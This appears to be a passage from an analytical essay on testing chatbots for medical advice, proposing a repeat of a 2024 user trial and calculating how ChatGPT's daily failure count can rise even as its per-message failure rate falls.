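Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. One reason for doubt, given in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), is that most tests skip the interview in which a doctor draws details out of a patient. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The 2026 paper examines whether models ask key questions first and correct patients' unsafe plans. That addresses one of the faults in Bean's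 transcripts but doesn't replace a trial with the public.

A repeat of Bean's trial with current models would be very useful, and it should also include at least one of the old models. People have had two more years of practice with chatbots, so comparing a new group with the 2024 participants would not separate improvements in the models from improvements in how people use them. Llama 3 would be a good choice of old model because its weights are public, so researchers can run the same version again. The trial would also need a new control group, since the tools people use at home change too.

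With 600 answers per model, as in the original study, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 5.4 points. That is small enough to detect a rise from 34% to 45%, but not one from 34% to 37%. Participants in the original received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, so the cost of paying participants need not prevent a repeat.

### Failures per message and failures per day

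A model can fail less often while the total number of failures grows, because people use it more. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. For the daily number of failures to stay level, the failure rate per message would have had to fall by

1 − 451 / 2,627 = 83%.

If 10% of messages had drawn a bad answer in June 2024, users would have received 45 million bad answers a day. Message volume grew nearly sixfold over the next year, so the rate would have had to fall by about 83%, to 1.7%, to keep the daily number the same. If the rate had halved to 5%, the number would still have nearly tripled, to 131 million. Even the improvement in Potts and Sudhof's replay, from 41.7% to just under 10% over several generations, was a fall of about 76%, less than the 83% needed.

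Work messages grew from 213 million to 716 million a day, so their failure rate would have had to fall by 70% to keep the number of failures level. Non-work messages grew from 238 million to 1,911 million a day, which would have required a fall of 88%. Questions about health, money and relationships are often in this second group.

Potts and Sudhof calculate that even a 1% failure rate would mean 26 million failures a day. That figure is too high because they apply a rate for whole conversations to a count of messages. If ChatGPT conversations average 2.5 user messages, as in WildChat, a 1% rate would mean about 10 million failed conversations a day.

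For a single user, the failure rate is usually the more useful figure, but it leaves out how many messages they send. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were sending more messages than before, regardless of when they had joined. Someone who sends twice as many messages each week to a model that fails half as often gets the same number of bad answers as before and more than twice as many good ones.

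Whether more failures mean more harm depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. A chatbot's bad answer adds little harm if a web search would have misled the user just as badly. In Bean's trial, however, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If people had switched from their usual sources to those models for such questions, they would have made more mistakes, even if each new model failed a little less often than the last.
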